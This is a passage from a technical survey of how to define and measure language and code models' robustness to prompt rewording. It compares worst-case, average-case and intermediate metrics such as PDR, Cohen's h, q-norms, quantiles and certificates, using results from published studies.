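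More recent models still perform poorly on some wordings. Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop that any single perturbation in a group causes, and by this measure commercial models lost about as much as open-weight ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly robust to irrelevant padding but not to changes to individual words or to added context. Paraphrases did comparatively little harm and sometimes improved the results of open-weight models. Their small effect is compatible with the large gaps in RobustAlpacaEval, because Romanou and colleagues average over a benchmark before looking for the worst perturbation, so gains on some tasks can hide losses on others.

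## Average-case definitions

If a model solves a task under 49 of 50 equally likely wordings, it scores 0% under a worst-case definition and 98% under an average-case definition. Wang and colleagues argue for averaging because people often worry about changes that arise naturally or at random, and usually care how a network performs across all the inputs it will receive. This applies to most users of a coding assistant, since no adversary chooses their typos.

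### The probability of success on one task

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define average-case robustness at a single input as the probability that a classifier keeps its prediction when random noise alters the input. For prompts, a perturbation distribution $P_x$ takes the place of the noise. It is a rule that gives each allowed change to the prompt $x$ a probability. If the model has to be correct, and not merely consistent, its success probability is

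$$p(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim P_x}\big[h(x') \in C(x)\big],$$

where $C(x)$ is again the set of correct programs.

The value of $p(x)$ also determines worst-case robustness if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the perturbation set is finite, and every change in the set has a probability above zero. Each failing change then lowers $p(x)$ by its own probability, so a harmful change exists exactly when $p(x) < 1$. This equivalence can fail without those conditions. A failing paraphrase with probability zero does not lower $p(x)$, and a model that samples its answers at random can have $p(x) < 1$ even if the wording makes no difference.

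The worst case gives little information about $p(x)$. Han and colleagues compare an input A, where the model is right on 99% of nearby inputs, with an input B, where it is right on only 1%. A worst-case definition treats A and B as equally non-robust, although almost any random change to B makes the model wrong. Han and colleagues consider the average better suited to debugging and understanding models, and the worst case better suited to security.

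To estimate $p(x)$, a researcher draws changes at random and counts the successes. If the true value is 90%, 100 draws give a standard error of 3 percentage points and 400 draws give 1.5, however large the perturbation set is. The estimate is also right on average, unlike the result of an incomplete search for the worst case. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 draws per image before their estimates for small image classifiers stabilized, so they derived faster formulas that treat the model as nearly linear around the input. The formulas require continuous inputs, so they don't apply to prompts. A prompt study can still use few draws per task if it averages over many tasks.

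### The distribution is part of the claim

The hypothetical model from the first section passes with probability 0.8 on the original prompt and 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 on four rewordings. With equal weights, the average over the rewordings is 0.7. If the fourth rewording makes up only 1% of real requests and the others share the rest equally, the average is 0.83. If it makes up 70%, the average is 0.46. Compared with the original prompt, the same model loses 10 points, gains 3 or loses 34 depending only on the weights, so an average-case figure can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution behind it.

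Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made the distribution explicit in an early definition for image classifiers. With $c$ for a random corruption such as fog or blur, they define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big],$$

where the probability of each corruption should approximate its frequency in the real world. (They also define a version that compares the new prediction with the old one, which is the prediction-change criterion inside an average.) The formula averages over corruptions and over images, and the order makes no difference, unlike in worst-case measures.

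The ImageNet-C benchmark has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and its main score gives each type equal weight. Snow therefore counts as much as JPEG compression, which surely affects far more photographs. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows the real frequencies, but they are still a choice of distribution over perturbations. A benchmark that applies each of its perturbations once per prompt makes the same choice, even if its designers don't say so.

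The mix of prompt changes can decide which model looks more robust. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues found that Qwen 8B lost 16.5 points to the worst kind of padding (extra characters around the prompt) and 0.6 to the worst kind of paraphrase, while GPT-5 lost 0.8 and 5.7. If these were average losses, GPT-5 would look more robust unless paraphrases made up more than about three quarters of the changes.

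### Points, percentages and Cohen's h

A study can report the success rate on perturbed prompts or how far that rate falls below the rate on the original prompts, and the two measures can rank models differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared two image classifiers, AlexNet and the newer ResNet-50. On corrupted images, ResNet-50's errors averaged about 77% of AlexNet's. But it also made fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), and when they subtracted each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet and, if anything, less so.

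The loss itself has several common forms. With $a$ for the success rate on original prompts and $b$ for the average rate on changed ones, the absolute drop is $a - b$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, introduced a relative version, the Performance Drop Rate:

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{b}{a}.$$

Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare models and datasets with very different starting scores, and they judged that absolute drops would mislead. The formula has the same form as ReCode's Robust Drop, which uses a worst-case score in place of $b$. Zhu and colleagues searched for altered prompts that were damaging, so their figures are not averages over random changes either.

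A third option is Cohen's $h$, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposed it for changes that arise without an attacker:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{b} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{a}.$$

A negative $h$ means a loss. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where observed success rates vary less by chance. This makes a given $h$ about equally easy to detect anywhere on the scale.

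Suppose one model falls from 90% to 80% and another from 20% to 10%:

| Measure | 90% to 80% | 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop (PDR) | 11% | 50% |
| Relative rise in failures | 100% | 12.5% |
| Size of Cohen's $h$ | 0.28 | 0.28 |

By the relative drop, the second model is much more fragile, but its failures rise by only an eighth, while the first model's failures double. Cohen's $h$ gives both models the same value because it treats successes and failures symmetrically. It still differs from the absolute drop, since a fall from 55% to 45% has an $h$ of only 0.20. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but a "small" effect can still double the number of failures.

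The relative drop treats gains and losses very differently. As Ackerman and colleagues point out, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a PDR of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a PDR of −700%. In terms of $h$, the two changes are −1.57 and +1.57. A few large gains can therefore dominate an average of PDRs. Zhu and colleagues tested Vicuna on prompts that had lowered the performance of another model, Flan-T5-large, and one type of attack had an average PDR of −139% with a standard deviation of 567 points. No PDR can exceed 100%, so a spread that wide can only come from very large relative gains, which require very low starting scores.

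A starting score of zero is worse still, because it makes the ratio undefined. Ackerman and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It wrongly answered yes to the original question, but it answered two of the five variants correctly, one written in capitals and the other with the first letter capitalized and the question mark removed. PDR cannot measure this improvement because the original score was zero.

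Leaving such tasks out biases the result. If each original prompt has a single pass or fail, every defined PDR is zero or more, so the average can never show an improvement. For example, if a model passes 50 of 100 tasks under both wordings, 10 only under the original, 35 only under the perturbed wording and 5 under neither, its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, yet the average PDR over the 65 defined tasks shows a 15% drop. Zhu and colleagues avoid this bias by dividing the totals for the whole dataset, which here gives a PDR of −42%, a gain.

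Cohen's $h$ is defined for every task. Ackerman and colleagues divide it by $\pi$ so that it runs from −1 to 1, and report both the signed average and the average absolute value. If each task has one rewording and a pass or fail on each side, the signed average is the change in accuracy and the average absolute value is the flip rate. Their study covered seven open models and three datasets, with several variants per question. The signed averages lay between −0.07 and 0, and the average absolute values between 0.04 and 0.18. Llama 3 70B fell only from 37% to 33% on factual questions, with a signed average of −0.04 but an average absolute value of 0.15, because gains on some questions offset much of the loss on others. They mark nearly all the average absolute values as statistically significant, but this adds little because an average of absolute values is above zero as soon as any result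 changes.

Publishing $a$ and $b$ is probably safest, because readers can compute any of the dataset-level measures from them but cannot recover $a$ and $b$ from a PDR.

### When the measures rank code models differently

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on altered prompts makes small code models more robust. They altered task descriptions in nine ways, including typos, inserted synonyms, and translation into another language and back. Their main measure, Relative Degradation, is the PDR of pass@1. The first table gives their results on HumanEval before any extra training, with the absolute drops and the values of $h$ computed from their pass rates.

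| Model | Original prompts | Changed prompts | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Size of $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B | 14.3% | 4.7% | 9.6 points | 67% | 0.34 |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 15.3% | 3.0% | 12.3 points | 80% | 0.46 |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 20.2% | 3.1% | 17.1 points | 85% | 0.58 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28.7% | 3.2% | 25.5 points | 89% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.4% | 20.2% | 29.2 points | 59% | 0.63 |

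DeepSeek-Coder is the least robust model by absolute drop, the most robust by relative drop and the second least robust by $h$. The absolute drop can make weak models look robust, since a model that starts at 14.3% cannot lose more than 14.3 points. For someone whose prompts contain such changes, accuracy on the changed prompts (the second column of figures) matters more than any of the three measures. DeepSeek-Coder solves at least four times as many tasks as any other model under those conditions.

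Losses of 59% to 89% are surprisingly large for an average. ReCode's much stricter worst-case scores fell by 47% to 60% for CodeGen models of a similar generation. The results after further training suggest that something other than wording contributed. These are averages over the models in the table plus a second, lower-precision version of CodeLlama:

| | No extra training | Trained on unaltered prompts | Trained on altered prompts |
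|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, original prompts | 26.1% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Pass@1, changed prompts | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| Relative drop | 78.2% | 12.8% | 8.2% |

Training on ordinary coding instructions, with no typos added, removed most of the loss. The models without this training may have been continuing garbled text instead of carrying out a request, though the experiment doesn't test this.

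Training on altered prompts lowered the relative drop further, from 12.8% to 8.2%. The success rate on changed prompts rose by only 0.5 points, while the rate on original prompts fell by 1.0. The gap between them narrowed, but about two thirds of that change came from doing worse on original prompts. StarCoderBase 1B is the clearest example. Compared with ordinary training, training on altered prompts lowered its pass rate from 21.3% to 20.2% on original prompts and from 17.9% to 17.7% on changed prompts. Its relative drop improved from 16% to 12% even though it did worse on both kinds of prompt.

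After either kind of training, CodeGen 2B scored about 4% higher, in relative terms, on changed prompts than on original ones. Liu and colleagues count this as weak robustness because they want the score not to change in either direction. The gain was half a point, less than one of the 161 tasks, so it hardly supports any conclusion. The distribution of prompt changes mattered more. With ordinary training, StarCoderBase 1B lost 33% under character changes but only 11% under sentence changes.

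### A distribution written as a program

Mahmud and colleagues solve the problem of the unstated distribution by writing it as a program. Each run of the program takes a code repository and produces a randomly rewritten variant that behaves the same. They then measure how much less often a coding agent fixes a reported issue in the variants than in the original repository. They change the code but leave the text of the issue as it is, so the results don't show how agents respond to rewording. The method would also work for prompts, and they mention Lumos, an existing language for writing distributions over prompts.

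For a task $i$ and a program $g$, let $D_i(g)$ be the distribution of variants that $g$ produces, let $i[C]$ be the task with the repository $C$ in place of the original, and let $p(i[C])$ be the probability that a single run of the agent solves it. The average success probability and the degradation are

$$\mu_i(g) = \mathbb{E}_{C \sim D_i(g)}\big[p(i[C])\big], \qquad \Delta_i(g) = \mu_i(g_{\text{id}}) - \mu_i(g),$$

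where $g_{\text{id}}$ is the program that changes nothing. Degradation is thus an absolute drop between two probabilities. The closer it is to zero, the better the agent copes with the rewrites that $g$ makes.

The program in their experiments builds a variant in three steps:

1. It picks three of the 14 meaning-preserving transformations at random.
2. For each one, it draws a number between 0 and 1. It always includes the files that the reference solution edits, and it includes every other source file with a probability equal to that number.
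3. In each included file, it applies the transformation to 70% of the places where the rules allow it.

The two transformations that plant decoys also have a limit on how many files they change. The transformations in a typical variant targeted about 7% of the source lines.

Because the distribution is explicit, readers can work out what it represents. Of the 364 ways to pick three transformations, only 20 draw solely from the six that resemble a developer's edits, so about 95% of variants include an odd transformation, such as adding a condition that always holds or splitting a string in two. The results therefore describe how agents perform on partly strange code and can't be read as the effect of ordinary refactoring. Mahmud and colleagues wrote a version of the program that uses only those six, but they have not run it.

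### Small drops and no stable ranking

They used 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks in two agent frameworks, which give a model its tools and carry out its commands. Mini-SWE agent offers only a command line, while OpenCode has a dozen tools and can hand work to sub-agents. Combining the four models, two frameworks and two benchmarks gives 16 configurations.

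To allow for differences from run to run, each combination of model and framework attempted every task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs. Running the agent once on each of 20 variants gives a more precise average than running it four times on each of five, because repetition can't correct for an unlucky choice of variants. But one run per variant is too few to tell whether a particular variant is hard.

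Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in six of them, whereas chance would produce about one. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. These intervals are approximate and apply only to the 54 chosen tasks. Mahmud and colleagues also calculate a stricter bound that holds at any sample size, but its margin of 7 to 8 points is larger than the largest drop observed. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved all 54 tasks, which leaves more room for its success rate to fall than to rise.

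No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of the four models with mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the largest with OpenCode (5.2 points). With mini-SWE agent, Claude lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro, but with OpenCode it lost the least of the four on SWE-bench Pro. Some of these changes in rank could be due to chance, since many of the drops are small compared with their margins of error. Either way, a buyer can't assume that a model that is robust in one framework will be robust in another.

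The frameworks themselves showed a steadier pattern. On average over the four models, the simpler one lost less on both benchmarks, even though it solved fewer of the original tasks on SWE-bench Pro:

| | mini-SWE agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Verified: original tasks solved | 89.05% | 81.20% |
| Verified: average drop | 1.25 points | 1.65 points |
| Pro: original tasks solved | 76.35% | 79.33% |
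| Pro: average drop | 1.88 points | 3.65 points |

Three tasks contributed about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. They lost nearly 40 points each, while the other 23 lost between 2 and 3 on average. The evidence about individual tasks is weak, however. With 20 runs on each side, only swings of about 25 points or more are detectable, and just 14 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration reached significance. At least two of those 14 were improvements, one of 55 points. The overall direction is clearer, since 142 combinations got worse and 80 got better.

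A variant can also raise an agent's costs without making it fail. Among the runs that solved their task on SWE-bench Verified, the variants raised costs in all eight configurations, by up to 23%. The agents' records suggest some reasons. In one run, for example, Claude searched a repository for a keyword from the issue and was misled by planted strings that contained it. Pass rates don't measure the extra cost, so a study of robustness in practical use might treat cost as a second target.

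### What an average can hide

The main objection to average-case definitions is that they hide rare, severe failures. Suppose an agent deletes a user's unsaved work under one wording in 1,000 and succeeds under all the others. Its average success rate is 99.9%, higher than the 99% of an agent that harmlessly fails a test under one wording in 100. A study with 20 random wordings would miss the deletion 98% of the time, and would need about 3,000 wordings for a 95% chance of seeing it.

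Mahmud and colleagues have a partial reply. Their program chooses variants without any feedback from the agent, so an adversary who picks the worst variant for each task can only do more damage. In symbols, with $C_0$ for the original repository,

$$\max_{C}\big[p(i[C_0]) - p(i[C])\big] \;\ge\; \Delta_i(g),$$

where the maximum covers every variant that the program can produce. An average drop is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case drop. If an agent loses 6.7 points to changes that nobody aimed at it, it would lose at least as much to targeted ones (apart from sampling error in the 6.7). The reply works only when the average drop is substantial. Qwen's 0.2 points are compatible with total failure on some variant that the program rarely produces.

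Better sampling can help when failures are rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, 2018) estimates the probability that a network violates a required property, using a rare-event method called multi-level splitting. The method samples in stages, each concentrated on inputs closer to a violation. Finding one violation proves that the property can fail, but finding none gives only a statistical estimate. For code, the method would need a score for how close a program came to failing, which a pass or fail result doesn't provide.

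A pass rate counts a deleted file and a missed edge case as one failure each. To account for severity, a researcher can assign a loss of 1 to the missed edge case and 1,000 to the deletion, and average the losses. The agent that deletes work then has an expected loss of 1 per request, against 0.01 for the other agent. The ranking now reflects the harm, but the estimate becomes very unstable, because most samples contain no deletion and a single deletion dominates the average of any sample that contains one.

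A high average limits how common bad wordings can be. If a model succeeds 99% of the time over a distribution of wordings, then the wordings on which it fails more than half the time make up less than 2% of that distribution. But the average doesn't show which wordings those are, or whether the model ever succeeds on them.

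## Definitions between the average and the worst case

An average score can be high even when a model fails badly on a small group of wordings, and a single garbled prompt can determine a worst-case score. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues think the measure people want very likely lies between the two. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which differ mainly in how they treat the rarest failures.

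One invented example can illustrate all of these definitions. A code model writes one program for each of 25 equally likely rewordings of a task, and the loss is the share of the task's ten tests that the program fails. Twenty programs pass every test. The other five have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The mean loss of 0.07 looks small, but one wording produces the maximum loss of 1.

### Raising the losses to a power

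Rice and colleagues measure robustness on an input with the $q$-norm of the loss over the perturbation distribution:

$$\|L\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P_x}\big[L(h(x'),\,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The norm raises every loss to the power $q$, averages the results and takes the $q$-th root. With $q=1$, it is the mean loss. As $q$ grows, the largest loss dominates the average, and the norm approaches the maximum. In the example, the squared losses add up to 1.22, so the norm for $q=2$ is $\sqrt{1.22/25} = 0.22$. It is 0.72 for $q=10$ and 0.97 for $q=100$.

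Intermediate values of $q$ can show where the ranking of two models reverses. Rice and colleagues compared a network trained on randomly perturbed images with one trained on the most damaging perturbations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the first network had the lower loss at $q=1$ (0.032 against 0.039) but the higher loss at $q=10$ (0.088 against 0.048). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the first network still had the lower loss at $q=10$ but had the higher loss at $q=100$.

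However, a reader can't interpret $q$ or the resulting number. A value of 0.72 at $q=10$ could mean that one program in 25 fails every test, as in the example, or that all 25 programs each fail 72% of the tests. A user's situation also gives no reason to choose $q=10$ over $q=20$.

The norm is also hard to estimate for large $q$, because random samples rarely include the high losses that dominate it. For an ordinary network on MNIST at $q=1000$, 2,000 random samples per image gave an estimate of 0.27, while a method that gradually concentrates its samples on damaging perturbations gave 4.46. A direct attack found an average loss of 11.6. The second method takes the geometric mean of the sampled losses, which is zero if any loss is zero, so it doesn't work with test results, where many losses are zero.

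If each result is a pass or a fail, the norm for a task with failure rate $f$ is $f^{1/q}$. On a single task, this only rescales the failure rate. When the norm is averaged across tasks, a larger $q$ penalizes failures spread across tasks more than failures concentrated in a few. Suppose one model fails half the wordings of one task and none of another, while a second model fails a quarter of the wordings of each. Both have a mean loss of 0.25, but at $q=2$ their average norms are 0.35 and 0.50, respectively.

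### Ignoring a fixed share of perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, replace $q$ with a parameter that has a plain meaning. Their definition, probabilistic robustness, requires a model to succeed on all but a share $\rho$ of perturbations. For a pass or fail result, a task counts as robust if

$$\Pr_{x' \sim P_x}\big[h(x') \notin C(x)\big] \le \rho,$$

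and the model's score is the share of tasks that meet this condition. With $\rho = 0.05$, the model may fail at most one rewording in twenty, weighted by how likely each rewording is.

For graded losses, Robey and colleagues use the $\rho$-essential supremum, the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$:

$$\inf\big\{u : \Pr_{x' \sim P_x}[L(h(x'),\,y) > u] \le \rho\big\}.$$

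In the example, each wording has a probability of 4%, so $\rho = 0.05$ allows the tester to ignore one of them. The value is then the second-largest loss, 0.4. With $\rho = 0.1$ it is 0.2, and with $\rho = 0.2$ it is 0, because only five of the 25 programs fail any test. With $\rho = 0$ it is the maximum, 1. (When there are infinitely many possible changes, even $\rho = 0$ ignores those with probability zero.)

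The argument for ignoring a few perturbations is that rare ones may cause most of the difficulty. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs to guard against these rare perturbations. They instead trained image classifiers to withstand most perturbations rather than all. On CIFAR-10, their method beat every alternative by six percentage points when the goal was to withstand 99% of perturbations. They also criticize the $q$-norm because the value of $q$ has no clear relation to the robustness it produces.

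Despite its name, this family of measures doesn't generally include the average. With $\rho = 0.5$ it gives the median loss, which equals the mean for symmetric distributions but not in general. In the example, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.07.

The bigger weakness is that the measure doesn't reflect how bad the excluded failures are. If the worst program in the example deleted the user's files, and the tester raised its loss from 1 to 1,000, the value at $\rho = 0.05$ would still be 0.4, while the $q$-norm would rise sharply. A study of agents that can do lasting damage therefore shouldn't rely on this measure alone. It could easily add the average loss over the worst wordings, which is 0.36 for the worst fifth of the example and would rise with the severity of the worst failure.

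### The 5th-percentile prompt

Quantiles are a more familiar way to express the same idea. Across the 25 programs, the 5th percentile of the share of tests passed is 60%, which corresponds to the loss of 0.4 at $\rho = 0.05$. Readers can interpret this number without knowing any theory, since it means that about 5% of wordings lead to programs that pass 60% of the tests or fewer.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, apply quantiles to whole benchmarks. With $Y_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$, and 0 otherwise, each template's score on $J$ questions is $S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j Y_{ij}$. The quantile function is then

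$$Q(p) = \inf\Big\{s : \tfrac{1}{I}\,\big|\{i : S_i \le s\}\big| \ge p\Big\},$$

where $I$ is the number of templates. They interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user with no such skill.

The order of averaging matters here as much as it does for worst-case scores. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks and 20 templates, each template fails two tasks, and each task fails under two templates. Every template then scores 90%, so the 5% quantile is 90%. But every task fails under 10% of the templates, so with $\rho = 0.05$ no task is probabilistically robust. Maia Polo and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they tested 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. The gap between the best and worst templates was typically about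 10 percentage points within a subject but relatively small after averaging over subjects.

Running 100 templates on a full benchmark is expensive. Their method, PromptEval, runs a small sample of template-question pairs and predicts the rest with a model from educational testing:

$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ measures how good the template is and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated quantiles over 100 templates using about as much compute as two ordinary evaluations. Extreme quantiles, including the 5% quantile that matters most for robustness, needed more data than the median.

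The formula also assumes that a better template is better for every question, so it can't represent the common case where a wording helps with some tasks and hurts with others. The estimates may still be good for benchmark totals, but they aren't suited to finding the bad wordings for a particular task. The MMLU templates differ in features such as colons and dashes, so their 5% quantile doesn't necessarily reflect performance on the prompts an inexperienced user would type.

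### Three passes out of five

For code, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, use a simpler intermediate rule. They extended ReCode's perturbations from Python to Java, C++ and JavaScript, and made five versions of each prompt for each type of change. Their strict rule, the same as ReCode's, requires the generated code to pass for all five versions, while their partial rule requires at least three. Their tests were demanding, averaging over 700 per problem.

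The two strongest of the six models were Magicoder 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Their pass rates in Java were:

| Type of change | Magicoder: original | Strict | Partial | Qwen: original | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 63% | 42% | 56% | 55% | 27% | 47% |
| Function name | 63% | 51% | 62% | 55% | 30% | 51% |
| Code syntax | 86% | 57% | 62% | 77% | 55% | 64% |
| Code format | 86% | 79% | 83% | 77% | 69% | 81% |

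(The original rates are higher in the last two rows because those prompts include the first half of a solution.)

Most of the apparent fragility depends on the rule. When the task description changed, Qwen lost 52% of its original pass rate under the strict rule and 14% under the partial one. Format changes lowered its pass rate under the strict rule but raised it under the partial one. The rule can also change how the models rank. On syntax, Magicoder is two points ahead under the strict rule and two points behind under the partial one, but two points is about three of the 164 tasks, so this reversal could easily be chance.

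The losses from syntax changes shrank least for Magicoder. Under the strict rule, much of its loss came from inserting code that never runs. Magicoder passed only 4% of tasks after that change, compared with 64% to 70% after each of the other five types. Some of those prompts may have been impossible to complete. The study's JavaScript example inserts a `while (false)` loop, which Java rejects because the loop's body can never run. But Magicoder also passed only 9% of tasks in JavaScript, where the loop is legal, so this can't be the whole explanation.

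A clear advantage of the partial rule is that it tolerates a few bad perturbations. Suppose each version independently has a 10% chance of altering the task. Under the strict rule, one altered version is enough to make an otherwise solved task fail, and 41% of tasks would have at least one. The partial rule requires at least three altered versions for such a failure, which only 0.9% of tasks would have.

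Its disadvantage is that it compares a majority vote with a single attempt. Suppose that a model solves every task with probability 0.7, whatever the wording, and that the attempts are independent. It passes 70% of tasks with the original prompt, 17% under the strict rule and 84% under the partial rule, even though wording has no effect. If the success probability is 0.3 instead, the pass rate falls from 30% with the original prompt to 16% under the partial rule. The partial rule therefore raises the scores of strong models and lowers those of weak ones, and some of the gains that Rabbi and colleagues report may have arisen this way. A fairer baseline would run the original prompt five times and apply the same rule to the results.

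Requiring success on three out of five versions is also a lenient standard. It amounts to probabilistic robustness with $\rho = 0.4$ over those five versions, and few users would call a tool robust if it failed on 40% of their phrasings.

### How many wordings a claim needs

Five versions are too few to support a strict claim about the wordings that nobody tested. If a model's true failure rate on a task is $f$, it passes $n$ independent random wordings in a row with probability $(1-f)^n$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every $f$ for which this probability is below 5%. The largest failure rate that remains possible is

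$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Random wordings, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 wordings, $3/n$ is a good approximation. A task that meets ReCode's standard of five passes out of five may still fail on nearly half of all wordings. With three passes out of five, the failure rate could be as high as 81%. In the example with 25 programs, one loss (4% of the sample) was above 0.4. If those wordings were random draws from a larger set, the true share of losses above 0.4 could be as high as 18%.

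If the test requires a perfect record on 59 wordings, a model that fails on only 1% of wordings still has a 45% chance of being rejected. Allowing one failure in 93 wordings gives the same protection against failure rates above 5%, and the model would then pass about 76% of the time. Allowing two failures requires 124 wordings for the same protection.

These numbers apply to each task separately. Testing all 164 HumanEval tasks with 59 wordings each takes 9,676 runs, which is practical for short functions but probably not for agents that work for hours. Pooling the results over tasks gives a much tighter bound on the average failure rate, but it doesn't show how many tasks meet a 5% limit, because a model that fails on 20% of a task's wordings will still pass five random ones about a third of the time.

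The calculation also assumes independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. Ten paraphrases that a language model writes in one response may share a sentence structure, and then they provide less evidence than ten independent ones. If the claim covers only a fixed list of templates, the tester can run the whole list and needs no bound.

### Certificates for random prompt changes

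A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a model's behavior on untested inputs. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) derives certificates for random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. If a prompt passes the paper's check, the model answers a randomly changed version correctly with probability at least $1-\phi$. This is probabilistic robustness for one prompt, with $\rho = \phi$.

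The check relies on the margin, which is the distance between the model's internal representation of the prompt and the boundary where a wrong answer would win. The margin is positive when the model is right. A change to the prompt shifts the margin by a random amount with mean $\mu$, which is negative if such changes tend to hurt. With $m(x)$ for the margin of the original prompt, the condition has the form

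$$m(x) > -\mu + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is an allowance for variation around the mean. One way to set the allowance is Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. If the standard deviation of the shift is $\sigma$, an allowance of $\sigma/\sqrt{\phi}$ is enough, or about $3.2\,\sigma$ for $\phi = 0.1$. For example, if changes reduce the margin by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the original margin must be above 4.2.

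Zhou and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the largest possible shift $c$ within a chosen range of perturbations:

$$\xi = c\sqrt{2\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \ln\frac{CV}{\phi - \varepsilon}.$$

Here $V$ is the volume of the range, $C$ limits how densely perturbations may cluster inside it, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a perturbation falls outside it. At $\phi = 0.1$ the allowance is at least $2.15\,c$. No perturbation in the range shifts the margin by more than $c$, so an example that meets this condition is safe against all of them. This version is therefore at least as strict as a worst-case check over the same range, although its stated guarantee is weaker.

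The experiments covered three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks where the first generated token is the answer. The perturbations were changes of format, such as different punctuation around option labels, or changes of text, such as typos and invisible characters. Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the perturbations had reduced accuracy. They also tested a correction, called debiasing, that predicts the typical shift and subtracts it from the model's scores. The table shows the average share of examples with a Chebyshev certificate at $\phi = 0.1$:

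| Model | Format changes | With debiasing | Text changes | With debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The models answered changed versions of the certified examples with nearly 100% accuracy, well above the guaranteed 90%. The certificates are thus conservative, and a missing certificate doesn't mean the model is fragile on that example. Debiasing lowered average accuracy on unchanged prompts in every group, by between 1% and 16% in relative terms.

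A second certificate covers new examples from the same source. If $s$ out of $n$ randomly chosen examples have individual certificates, then with confidence $1-\psi$ the model's accuracy on randomly changed examples is at least

$$(1-\phi)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{s}{n} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2n}}\Big\}.$$

Zhou and colleagues held out 30 examples per task for this purpose and set $\psi = 0.05$, which makes the square root 0.25. Even if all 30 examples had certificates, the guaranteed accuracy would be only 68%. The actual guarantees averaged between 0.4% and 19% before debiasing and between 5% and 43% after.

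The main theorem assumes that perturbations rarely fall outside the range and don't cluster too densely within it, compared with a uniform distribution. No distribution over prompts strictly meets the second assumption, because texts are separate points and a continuous uniform distribution gives any list of separate points a probability of zero. The theorem is therefore at best an approximation for text, though the Chebyshev version doesn't need this assumption if the true mean and variance of the shift are known. In practice, Zhou and colleagues estimated the range from half of the perturbed samples, so the error in that estimate also affects the guarantee. The certificate for new examples also assumes that the perturbation doesn't depend on the example, which would be false if users made more typos in longer requests.

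The certificates don't yet extend to code. Whether a program is correct depends on many tokens, and a test result has no margin to measure. Zhou and colleagues tried debiasing on short generated answers and summaries, but issued certificates only for classification. A tester who can run the model and check its answers can use a simpler method that needs no access to the model's internals. If 29 random wordings of a task all succeed, the success rate is at least 90% with 95% confidence.

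## Separating the effect of wording from other variation

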